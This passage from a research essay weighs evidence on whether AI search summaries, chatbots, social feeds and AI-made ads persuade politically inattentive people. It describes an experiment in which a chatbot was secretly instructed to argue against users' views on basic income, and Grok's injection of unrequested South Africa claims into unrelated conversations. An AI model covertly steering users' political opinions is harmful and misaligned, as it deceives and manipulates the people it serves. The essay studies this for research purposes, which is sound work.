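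*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) covered a more political topic, attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experiment randomly assigned participants to AI-supported search results that favored or opposed the system, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller one. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

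This comes closer to premise 2, because people who have heard of an obscure voting reform probably follow politics more than people who have not. But having heard of one reform only shows knowledge of a single issue. Many politically attentive people live in places that have never considered ranked-choice voting, and they might be as easy to persuade as anyone else.

The two experiments produced conflicting results about trust in AI. Xu and colleagues found that benefits summaries moved attitudes more among people who trusted AI more. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted information, while people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs (roughly, that machines are more objective than humans) were more susceptible. General trust in AI is therefore a poor predictor of who will be persuaded. Distrust is also common among independents. In the May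 2026 poll, 56% of them said that neither AI tools nor the candidates gave accurate information about candidates, compared with 36% of all voters.

### Whether real summaries favor one side

In both experiments, the researchers chose the information's slant. A study by the sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues instead tested what a chatbot writes when nobody asks it to take a side. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests calling for more academic representation of ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, and others read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate.

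The participants then gave their opinions on strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice. On a five-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, people who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who had read summaries from the neutral request averaged 3.57. So a summary can shift opinions without errors or any instruction to persuade, though the shift here was only a tenth of a point. Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant mainly moved people who were already conservative. That difference is hard to explain if people accept whatever they don't know enough to question.

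Karell and colleagues deliberately chose events that few people know about. Karell told Dolan that famous events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced no effect because people already have firm opinions about them. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it. Choosing obscure events also made the participants more alike in what they knew, since even someone who follows politics every day may never have heard of the Seattle strike. The results therefore suggest that people are open to influence on unfamiliar topics, but they do not show that inattentive people are more open to it than others.

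Google Search also differs from GPT-4o because it writes its summaries from web pages. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources, and that only 5% of summaries linked to news sites. A summary that draws heavily on Wikipedia may differ less from Wikipedia than GPT-4o's summaries did.

Several recent audits examine accuracy rather than slant. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarizes an analysis of more than 150,000 AI answers about 63 close races, including answers from Google's summaries and AI Mode. The analysis found inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, and large differences between answers in English and Spanish. A wrong deadline could keep someone from voting, but wrong answers do not push opinion in one direction unless most of the mistakes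 favor the same side.

The wording of the query may also matter. Puschmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to choose search terms that matched their political leanings, and Google then returned results from their own side. If AI summaries respond in the same way, an attentive conservative who types "why rent control fails" would mostly read arguments they already accept, while an inattentive person who types "what is rent control" would get Google's default answer. A slight political lean in that answer would then most affect people who don't know enough to ask a loaded question.

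### Which group changes more overall

A rough calculation shows how these steps combine. Suppose that 10% of the least interested people search for a party or politician at least once. Puschmann and colleagues found that each of the three steps up their scale of political interest multiplied the odds of doing so by 1.64, so the figure for the most interested people would be about 33%. Suppose also that half of these searches produce a summary, as in Australia, and that 60% of people read it, which is the share of Americans who say they ever read such summaries.

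The table uses Xu and colleagues' results for the effect of reading, treating the least interested people as one step less familiar with the subject than average and the most interested as one step more familiar. Changes are in points on the six-point attitude scale.

| | Least interested | Most interested |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a party or politician | .10 | .33 |
| Read a summary as a result | .03 | .10 |
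| Change if they read a benefits summary | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Average change across the group | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Change if they read a harms summary | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average change across the group | 0.012 | 0.039 |

A benefits summary moves the least interested people three times as much as the most interested, but they are a third as likely to read one, so the average change is almost the same in both groups. A harms summary moves readers in both groups equally, so the average change is more than three times as large among the most interested, who are more likely to read it. All these averages are tiny, and they would be even smaller if real summaries lean as little as GPT-4o's history summaries did.

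The calculation counts each person's searches only once, although interested people search for politics more often. The table therefore overstates the support for the claim that inattentive people are the most affected. But interested people have often heard the same message elsewhere, so a summary may add less for them.

Practical questions give a different result. Suppose 30% of each group types a question about fluoride in tap water, because everyone drinks the water. If 60% of these questions produce a summary and 60% of people read it, 11% of each group would read one. A summary of fluoride's benefits would then change the least interested group by an average of 0.06 points and the most interested by 0.02, while a summary of its harms would change both by 0.04. There is therefore most reason to worry about search summaries when people ask everyday questions with political answers. Even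 then, inattentive people would change more than others only if summaries are more persuasive to people who know less about politics, and the experiments so far have measured only what people know about the issue.

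## Whether chatbots and built-in assistants bring politics to people who do not ask

Users pick the subject when they talk to a chatbot or a built-in assistant, so someone with no interest in politics can use one every day for recipes, emails and homework without ever encountering a political argument. They will come across politics only if an everyday question turns out to have a political answer or the assistant brings the subject up.

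### How often politics comes up

The most detailed public figures concern Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% dealt specifically with elections or voting, and in about 0.01% (roughly 25 conversations) the user asked whom or what to vote for.

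The broad figure depends heavily on what counts as politics. It includes people following the news, researching policy for work and finding their way around government services. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, "politics and public record", and found less than a tenth of that share for April and May. For the September analysis, Claude sorted the conversations by answering a written question about each one. Anthropic warns that this method is sensitive to the question's wording and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

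For inattentive people, the broad figure of 5.75% is probably more relevant than the 0.51%. A conversation about how to appeal a cut in food stamps, for example, would probably count only toward the broad figure, because it involves a government service.

People use chatbots for politics much more around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity stayed below 0.5% for most of 2024 and reached just over 1% in the last weeks of the campaign.

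Most people who asked AI about the 2026 midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests that hardly anyone follows closely, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Even a voter who keeps up with national politics may know nothing about two candidates for county judge, so the usual difference between attentive and inattentive people may matter little in these contests.

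None of these figures shows how interested in politics the users were. Velez and colleagues think the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged. Undecided voters in the May 2026 poll were less likely to use chatbots for politics, which fits that view. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a faint hint in the other direction. It found that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%, and the biggest rise was in Oregon, which also had the highest turnout of the states that voted that month. If high turnout means more casual voters take part, some of them may have been asking Claude for help. But Oregon is only one state, and it differs from the others in many ways.

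Claude's users are also a small group. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI found that about 4% of US adults had used it in the past week. These people chose to open the app, so their use is a poor guide to AI that reaches people by default. Comparable figures for the assistants inside messaging, office and phone software are scarce. People may use those assistants for narrower jobs, such as shortening an email, in which case politics would come up even less often. Or they may ask whatever they would otherwise have typed into a search box.

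### When a chatbot changes the subject

An assistant can bring up politics without being asked. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about South Africa even into conversations about sinus treatments. The episode lasted a day, according to the headline of a New York Times column that Velez and colleagues cite.

While the episode lasted, Grok showed the claims to users who had asked about something else, which no search summary could do. Whether users saw the claims therefore did not depend on their interest in politics. In terms of Zaller's model, this removed most of the gap in reception between attentive and inattentive people.

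Grok's shift to politics was also so clumsy that it probably narrowed the gap in acceptance between politically attentive and inattentive people, because anyone can notice when an answer about a blocked nose turns to South Africa. The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can put politics in front of people who did not ask for it, but not that they believed what they read.

A company that wanted to persuade people without their noticing would have to let its assistant make the argument only when the conversation was already close to the subject. The argument would then seem less suspicious, but many users would never see it. Velez and colleagues measured both effects in an experiment.

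### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled, and 3,160 were active enough to take part in the main experiment. Participants used a chatbot built for the study, which had web search, voice and file uploads and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to it.

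For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to the chatbot. They received no arguments about basic income during this time. Their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
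|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income when it saw an opening | About autumn |
| Open | 632 | Ordinary | Chatbot argued openly against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

The covert assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. It could do so only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation. A filter deleted some forced-sounding insertions before the user saw them.

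Velez and colleagues picked basic income to give the assistant a good chance. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects to things people discuss anyway, like losing a job or paying the bills. They also paid participants for each week they had at least ten conversations, which gave the assistant more openings than ordinary use would have.

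The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of the chatbot's daily news digest and added suggested economic topics to its home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the covert group's share rose to 60%, which would have taken 11 more weeks at the earlier pace. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

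The hidden instruction's effect depended on what people chose to discuss, while the digest and the suggestions influenced that choice. A messaging app whose assistant offers questions to tap, or opens with the day's news, therefore works partly like a feed. Such features may expose inattentive people to more politics than a hidden instruction to argue would.

The covert assistant shifted opinion about basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error that runs from zero to about twice that. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The covert assistant would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

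On a five-point scale, the covert effect is about as large as the average effect that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for campaign advertisements. Their participants had to watch the advertisements, whereas the covert figure includes people the arguments never reached, so the assistant did slightly better than the comparison suggests. The effect was still very small, and weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear sign that it was growing.

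### Too few openings, and too little said

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on people who met the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided it by the difference the covert instruction made to exposure. It raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not argue that side.) The calculation is:

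0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

It assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable.

Weak persuasion limited the assistant's effect more than low exposure did. If everyone the assistant reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect across the group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Failing to reach about half the group therefore explains the drop from 0.36 to 0.18. The remaining drop, from 0.18 to 0.034, is more than fivefold and comes from how little the arguments moved the people who met them.

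Part of that weakness may be due to people not reading the message. The chatbot's records show only that the words appeared on the screen. The sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A person who wanted help with a budget could easily skim past two sentences about government payments.

The models were able to change people's opinions. When the researchers asked paid survey participants to have a single conversation about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, compared with a conversation on another subject.

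Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the weak effect either. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant. Some participants' assistants had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others' gave both sides. The one-sided assistant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, even though its instructions were also hidden. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the whole conversation is about the topic than when the argument is an aside.

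More of these asides did not persuade people more. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Even the top third had only about two asides in eight weeks, so the experiment can't show what twenty would do.

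Timing may matter more. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for an aside in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. This comparison is not randomized, so the gap may reflect differences between people who talk about money the day before a survey and people who don't. It could also mean that the effect of an aside fades within days.

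### What the experiment implies for inattentive people

Velez and colleagues planned comparisons across 17 subgroups. They mention larger effects among the heaviest early users of the platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, though most of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance. People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021, a difference that could also be due to chance. They do not single out political interest. Participants averaged 3.3 on a four-point scale of political interest and voted more often than other registered voters, so the experiment included few of the people Zaller had in mind.

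Even if inattentive people responded to an aside twice as strongly as the people in the experiment, and met asides equally often, their average change would be only about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect one open conversation had on an ordinary participant. For the covert assistant to match that effect, inattentive people would have to be more than ten times as responsive as the people in the experiment.

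The issue determines whether politically attentive and inattentive users would see an assistant's political asides equally often. On the researchers' platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, and economic problems 1.8%. People ask about wages and rent whether or not they follow politics, so an assistant that argues about basic income could plausibly reach both groups at similar rates.

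Most subjects that campaigns fight over come up far less often. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7% of conversations, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%. Members of the covert group had about 65 conversations each. If these subjects came up at the same rate for everyone, about 37% of people would have discussed the war at least once, 18% immigration and 3% abortion. Interested people probably have most of these conversations, which would make the figures lower for inattentive people. A covert assistant would also miss many openings. Even on basic income, the assistant used only 11% of the conversations that seemed to offer one.

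So an assistant that raises politics only when the conversation naturally leads there can reach inattentive people on pocketbook issues, but mostly won't reach them on immigration or abortion. Covert persuasion might also be less effective on those two issues, because people have firmer opinions about them. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

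The researchers changed only the assistant's written instructions, and they kept those restrained. A determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. It would have had years to earn its users' trust, instead of four weeks. On the other hand, it wouldn't normally pay people to chat, and its users wouldn't have signed a consent form saying they might see persuasive information, as the participants did.

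### What the users noticed

People in the covert group partly noticed the persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants did, and they did not send clearly fewer messages.

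Arguing more forcefully would probably have annoyed people more. The researchers took opening messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income and generated new replies using the instructions for open persuasion. They then scored both sets with a separate model that predicts which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, and the difference came entirely from open replies that raised basic income.

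Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who notice it may leave. This is convincing for standalone chatbots, whose users can easily switch to a competitor, but less so for built-in assistants. People use a messaging app because their friends are on it, and few would give it up over an irritating chatbot. They might stop using the chatbot, though, which would also end the persuasion.

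Outsiders can also catch a company that covertly uses its chatbot to make political arguments. Those arguments have to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors can ask the same questions every week and look for changes. An assistant that leans left or right on every issue would be easier to catch than one that argues about a single policy, because the bias would appear in more answers.

### What it costs to start a political conversation

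The open conversation was so much more effective that a campaign might prefer to drop the secrecy and get people talking. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) worked out what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint; the Journal of Experimental Political Science published a version in 2026.

The first experiments used forced exposure. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive. Each initially raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that gain remained some five weeks later. In another, covering immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

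Chen and colleagues then considered three ways to recruit people for political conversations. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, ran another that offered $1, and calculated the price of recruiting through Prolific. They assumed each conversation would have the same 5-point effect as in the experiment. For comparison, they calculated the cost of a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip.

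| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Conversation, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Conversation, paid $1, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Conversation through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the unpaid conversations, for example, $3.68 / 0.05 is about $74.

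Chatbots look cheaper in this table because the comparison assumes that they would keep all of their effect outside a study, while the advertisement would keep only 1%. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest. If the advertisement kept 14%, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots. If both kept 14%, the conversations would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated what chatbots can do, since the conversations they collected through Meta suggested that people there were less willing to engage than Prolific's paid participants.

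The recruitment numbers don't depend on any of those assumptions and are more telling. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, or fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

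### The costs a default assistant would remove

Of the $3.68 spent on each unpaid conversation, about five cents paid for running the chatbot and the rest went on finding people. A company with an assistant in a messaging app already has users, so it could avoid spending the other $3.63. By the same arithmetic, persuading a voter would then cost $1.

That alarming figure covers only the cost of conversations that take place. A company with a default assistant does not have to advertise the chatbot, but it still has to get people to spend several minutes discussing college tuition with it. In the Meta test, more than 99% of the people who saw the paid advertisement did not get as far as a second message, and a button in a messaging app is just as easy to ignore. Inattentive people presumably have the least reason to press it to talk about politics. If the assistant discussed politics only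 with people who chose to, it would mostly reach those who were already interested.

The covert method avoids this problem because nobody has to agree to a political conversation. Adding a few lines to an assistant's instructions costs a company almost nothing. The estimated shift is 1 percentage point, which would be a million people among 100 million users, but the margin of error runs from 3.7 points in the intended direction to 1.6 points in the opposite one, so the true effect could be zero. The method is also available only to whoever controls the assistant, so a campaign can't buy a change to the instructions the way it buys an advertisement unless the company sells one. A campaign can try to influence the web pages that chatbots draw on, which Velez and colleagues describe as a growing concern but did not test.

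A practical question could lead someone who ignores politics into a long conversation without anyone recruiting them, which neither method manages. Suppose that someone who never follows the news asks the assistant in their messaging app why their health insurance has gone up, and keeps asking for ten minutes. They started the conversation and are paying attention, and the assistant has far more room to argue than in a two-sentence aside. If it had hidden instructions to blame one party, the situation would be closer to the social media pilot than to the eight-week experiment. In the pilot, a slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Its participants were paid to discuss the subject, whereas this person would keep asking because the answer affects their budget.

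Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasion by ordinary chatbots, so an assistant without instructions to take a side is much less of a concern. When an inattentive person asks about their insurance, how much their opinions change therefore depends mainly on whether someone has given the assistant those instructions.

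## Whether social media feeds and AI-made advertisements reach inattentive people

A social media feed, unlike a search summary, can show politics to someone who never types a political question. But people's interest in politics still affects what they see, because ranking software shows them more of what they have watched, liked and clicked before. The earlier invented example, in which a feed reached half of every group, left out this effect.

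### How ranking software sorts people

According to *News Won’t Find Me?* (Merten, Metoui and colleagues, 2022), whether news appears in users' feeds depends on which accounts they follow, what they click and share, and what their friends react to. The software also recommends what similar users liked, so a person who loves a television show may see less news because the show's other fans rarely click on it.

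Someone who finds politics dull will often signal this in each of these ways, since friends tend to share interests. Research described by UC Davis also found that most American Twitter users did not follow any of the political and media figures on the researchers' list.

Merten and colleagues measured how often news outlets appeared in people's Facebook feeds in the Netherlands. From June 2017 to June 2018, 413 people used a browser plug-in that recorded their visits to news and social media sites, and the researchers could match Facebook feed contents to survey answers for 115 of them. Among people with the least interest in politics, an average of 2.8% of the items in the feed named or linked to a news outlet, compared with 10.1% among those with the most interest. Education and income made no clear difference.

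The true gap may be wider, because the researchers had to leave out 67 people whose feeds contained nothing from the news outlets on their list, and many of those people were probably uninterested. But the data cover only computers, not phones, and not every news item is political.

How a platform classifies a person's interests also matters for what they see, separately from their actual interests. Thorson, Cotter and colleagues compared survey answers with the interest categories in participants' Facebook accounts. People whom Facebook had classed as interested in news or politics tended to get more of it in their feeds, even after accounting for how interested they said they were. An inattentive person who once watched a political clip might therefore be classed as interested and see more politics than they would choose.

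### How much politics gets through

Feeds sorted by interest still show people some politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that about a third of political posts came from pages that were not about politics. For instance, a fishing group might complain about a new license fee, and people who follow it for the fishing would see the complaint. Such posts persisted even as Facebook reduced exposure to political and news pages. Most of the content people could have seen was still nonpolitical. Political exposure differed starkly between young and old users, which may partly reflect older people's greater interest in politics.

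TikTok is more likely to reach young people who ignore politics. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, note that 56% of US adults under 34 use it and that it has a distinctive centralized recommendation system. For *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), researchers created about 200 automated accounts in four groups and recorded what TikTok showed them. Every group saw campaign posts, apparently because the posts were popular. The group averages ranged from 9.6 to 18.0 campaign posts, and groups that followed more news channels saw more.

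That gap is much smaller than the one in the Dutch Facebook feeds, but automated accounts don't skip videos out of boredom. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an audit that ran test accounts for 27 weeks, shows that recommendations follow what an account has already watched, so a person who swipes past every candidate would probably see fewer of them over time.

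Records from real users suggest that feeds contain little political content. *Political content and news exposure* examined the TikTok histories of German users before the 2025 federal election and found that about 5% of the videos were political. Most of these matched the user's stated political preferences, so they are a poor source of the unwelcome messages that premise 2 is about. Conference notes on the blog snurb.info give the same 5% figure for 688 German watch histories, from users who leaned left.

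Kellogg Insight describes a study of American phones that found even less exposure. It logged election-related words on people's screens, in every kind of app, from September to November 2024. The median person saw such words for about 21 seconds a day, out of five and a half hours on the phone, and only about one in five saw them for more than a minute a day. The true figure is higher, because the method would miss uncaptioned videos of candidates speaking, but a few minutes a week is far from the very intense message in the model.

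A company can change how much political content all its users see at once. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% over those years and rose again after the company reversed its policy in 2025. In terms of Zaller's model, such a decision changes the intensity of political messages, whereas personal ranking determines how steeply reception rises with political awareness. Inattentive people could therefore see more politics when the company increases the amount, even if they still see less than everyone else.

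### Whether chance encounters narrow the gap

Communication researchers call unchosen contact with news "incidental exposure", and many of them hoped that it would help uninterested people catch up. *Online Incidental Exposure to News Can Minimize Interest-Based Political Knowledge Gaps* uses data from US adults who were surveyed twice during the 2012 election and from another group surveyed twice in 2016. In both years, chance exposure to online news promoted learning, which can narrow the knowledge gap between interested and uninterested people. But Ahmed, Gil-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Pathways from incidental news exposure to political knowledge*, ran two American studies, during and outside an election period, and found no significant direct link between incidental exposure and knowledge.

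The panel surveys don't necessarily conflict with the Dutch tracking data. Uninterested people could see much less news than others but learn more from each item, because more of it is new to them. The gap in knowledge would then shrink even if the gap in exposure stayed wide. The surveys also rely on people's memory of what they saw, and Merten and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much news they use.

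*Scanning vs. Thorough Processing the News* (Nanz, Kaskeleviciute and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who skim past news they come across by accident from people who process it thoroughly. Only the second group has clearly received a message in Zaller's sense. In the Dutch data, more interested people opened more news stories through social media, but interest had no clear effect on how many they opened from a news site's own pages, presumably because people who visit such a site already want news.

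People went on to more news 22% of the time after opening a story through social media, compared with 41% after opening one through a news site. An inattentive person who opens a political story from a feed will therefore usually stop there, without reading a reply from the other side. Merten and colleagues also cite research suggesting that news in a Facebook feed can leave uninterested people feeling informed without knowing the facts.

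### Experiments that changed the ranking

The studies so far describe what people see. Testing whether ranking changes opinions requires assigning different feeds to different people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this without the company's help in the summer of 2023. They paid active US users to stay on either X's default ranked feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it.

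Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This intention-to-treat effect is more than three times as large as the effect of eight weeks with the covert assistant. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher, and the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 points lower. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change.

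Switching the other way, from the ranked feed to a chronological one, had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following them after the ranking stops. That could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election, also found no change in political attitudes. Another problem with that design, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), is that a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through the ranked feed and shared, so no participant fully escaped the ranking.

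The difference between the two directions makes it hard to draw conclusions about inattentive people. Three-quarters of the participants were on the ranked default when the experiment began. The rest had chosen the chronological feed, and they were somewhat more likely to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%). So the clear effect comes from the more news-minded group. If the ranked feed had already changed the opinions of people who never touched the setting, turning it off for seven weeks might not reveal that change.

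The sample was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, but a split by party strongly suggested that the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The ranked feed mainly boosted conservative posts, so many of the people whose views changed were seeing posts that matched their leanings. Zaller expected attentive people to change most in that situation. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it provides no evidence that inattentive people are easier to persuade.

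X was also unusually political in 2023. About 50% of posts in its ranked feed and 47% in its chronological feed were political, compared with 5% of the videos in the German TikTok histories. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among people who use X irregularly, a group that probably includes most of its politically inattentive users.

Other experiments have changed feeds in more targeted ways. Gauthier and colleagues describe one on X in which a browser extension moved posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down, which affected how people felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a test of five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 social media users, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. Four aimed to reduce polarization and one added news. Most of the main outcomes concern hostility, well-being and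 engagement, so the study is less informative about whether people accept particular political arguments. *Social News and Civic Engagement* reports a Facebook test from the 2012 election in which showing people more political content shared by others slightly raised the share who said they had voted.

### Posts that AI wrote

In all of these experiments, AI at most chose and ordered the posts. None tested whether AI-written posts change more minds than human-written ones or reach different people.

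*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a Twitter experiment in which realistic bot accounts sent users AI-written comments encouraging them to follow the news, whether or not the users cared about politics. The largest increases in liking news posts came from people who had already tweeted about politics. The comments did not get people who had never done so to follow more news accounts or to share or like political posts.

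One would expect this pattern if people who dislike politics skim past it even when it is addressed to them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because many people follow politics closely without tweeting about it, and the uninterested group probably included some of them. The researchers also did not measure political attitudes, and someone can absorb a claim without liking or sharing anything. Finally, the bots promoted news in general, which is less likely to interest a bored person than a joke about a governor.

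Ranking software treats AI-made videos much like any others, so people who skip politics will tend to see fewer political ones. The main way around this is to make political content look like something else. X's ranked feed contained more posts from entertainment accounts than the chronological feed did (52% compared with 42%), and AI makes it cheap to turn a political attack into a song or a sketch. A fan of musicals might watch a parody to the end before caring who paid for it. It is unclear how often this happens, and there are few figures on how much of the political content in people's feeds is AI-made.

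### Advertisements that use AI

A user's past behavior strongly influences which ordinary posts they see. A campaign, however, can pay to show an advertisement to an audience it picks, including people who have ignored politics for years. Advertisements are therefore a more direct threat than ordinary posts to the protection inattentive people get from choosing what they see.

*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online advertisement that a conservative group published in the Texas Senate race. In it, the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". It drew millions of views. Many attentive viewers would have known, or soon read, that the performance was fake, but inattentive viewers were less likely to come across the correction.

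Campaigns spent far more on promoting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, relays a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put this spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 level. The multiple is so large mostly because the implied 2024 total was only about $60,000. Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, reports that political advertising of all kinds cost more than $12 billion, so AI-made advertisements accounted for about 1.5% of the total.

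The count of AI-made advertisements is probably too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers find them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals themselves. These methods are more likely to catch a striking fake than an AI-made background. By early September, the researchers had identified 164 advertisements, with just under $80 million spent on them. Of these, 69% had no AI disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a similar figure, more than 70%, for campaign videos in October.

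About 90% of the AI-made advertisements in Deck's report came from Republican-affiliated groups, but Greenwood's figures for all advertising are much closer to even, at $5.51 billion for Republicans and $5.11 billion for Democrats. An inattentive voter who saw the Talarico parody could therefore easily have seen a conventionally filmed Democratic advertisement during the same football game.

This spending is not evidence of persuasion. The $187 million mostly paid for getting people to see the advertisements, and the same advertisements might have worked just as well with actors instead of AI. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their effect on the election was not yet known. In 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, even people who had to watch a campaign advertisement were barely persuaded, which gives little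 reason to expect a large effect.

### Whom the advertisers pick

It is much less clear whether campaigns aim these advertisements at inattentive voters. The spending counts cover sponsors and amounts, not how closely the audience follows politics, and good public evidence on this is hard to find. Campaigns have a reason to target disengaged voters, because YouGov found that their support swings more. But fewer than half of the Outsiders in the Pew survey said they had voted in 2024, so a campaign that pays to reach all of them would spend more than half its money on people who may not vote.

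A platform's guesses about people could also steer advertisements toward those already interested in politics. Facebook offers advertisers the categories that Thorson and colleagues studied, and a campaign that targets people "interested in politics" will miss nearly everyone who avoids politics. Platforms may also class richer and better-educated users as interested in news, which may affect the advertisements they get, according to conference notes on snurb.info.

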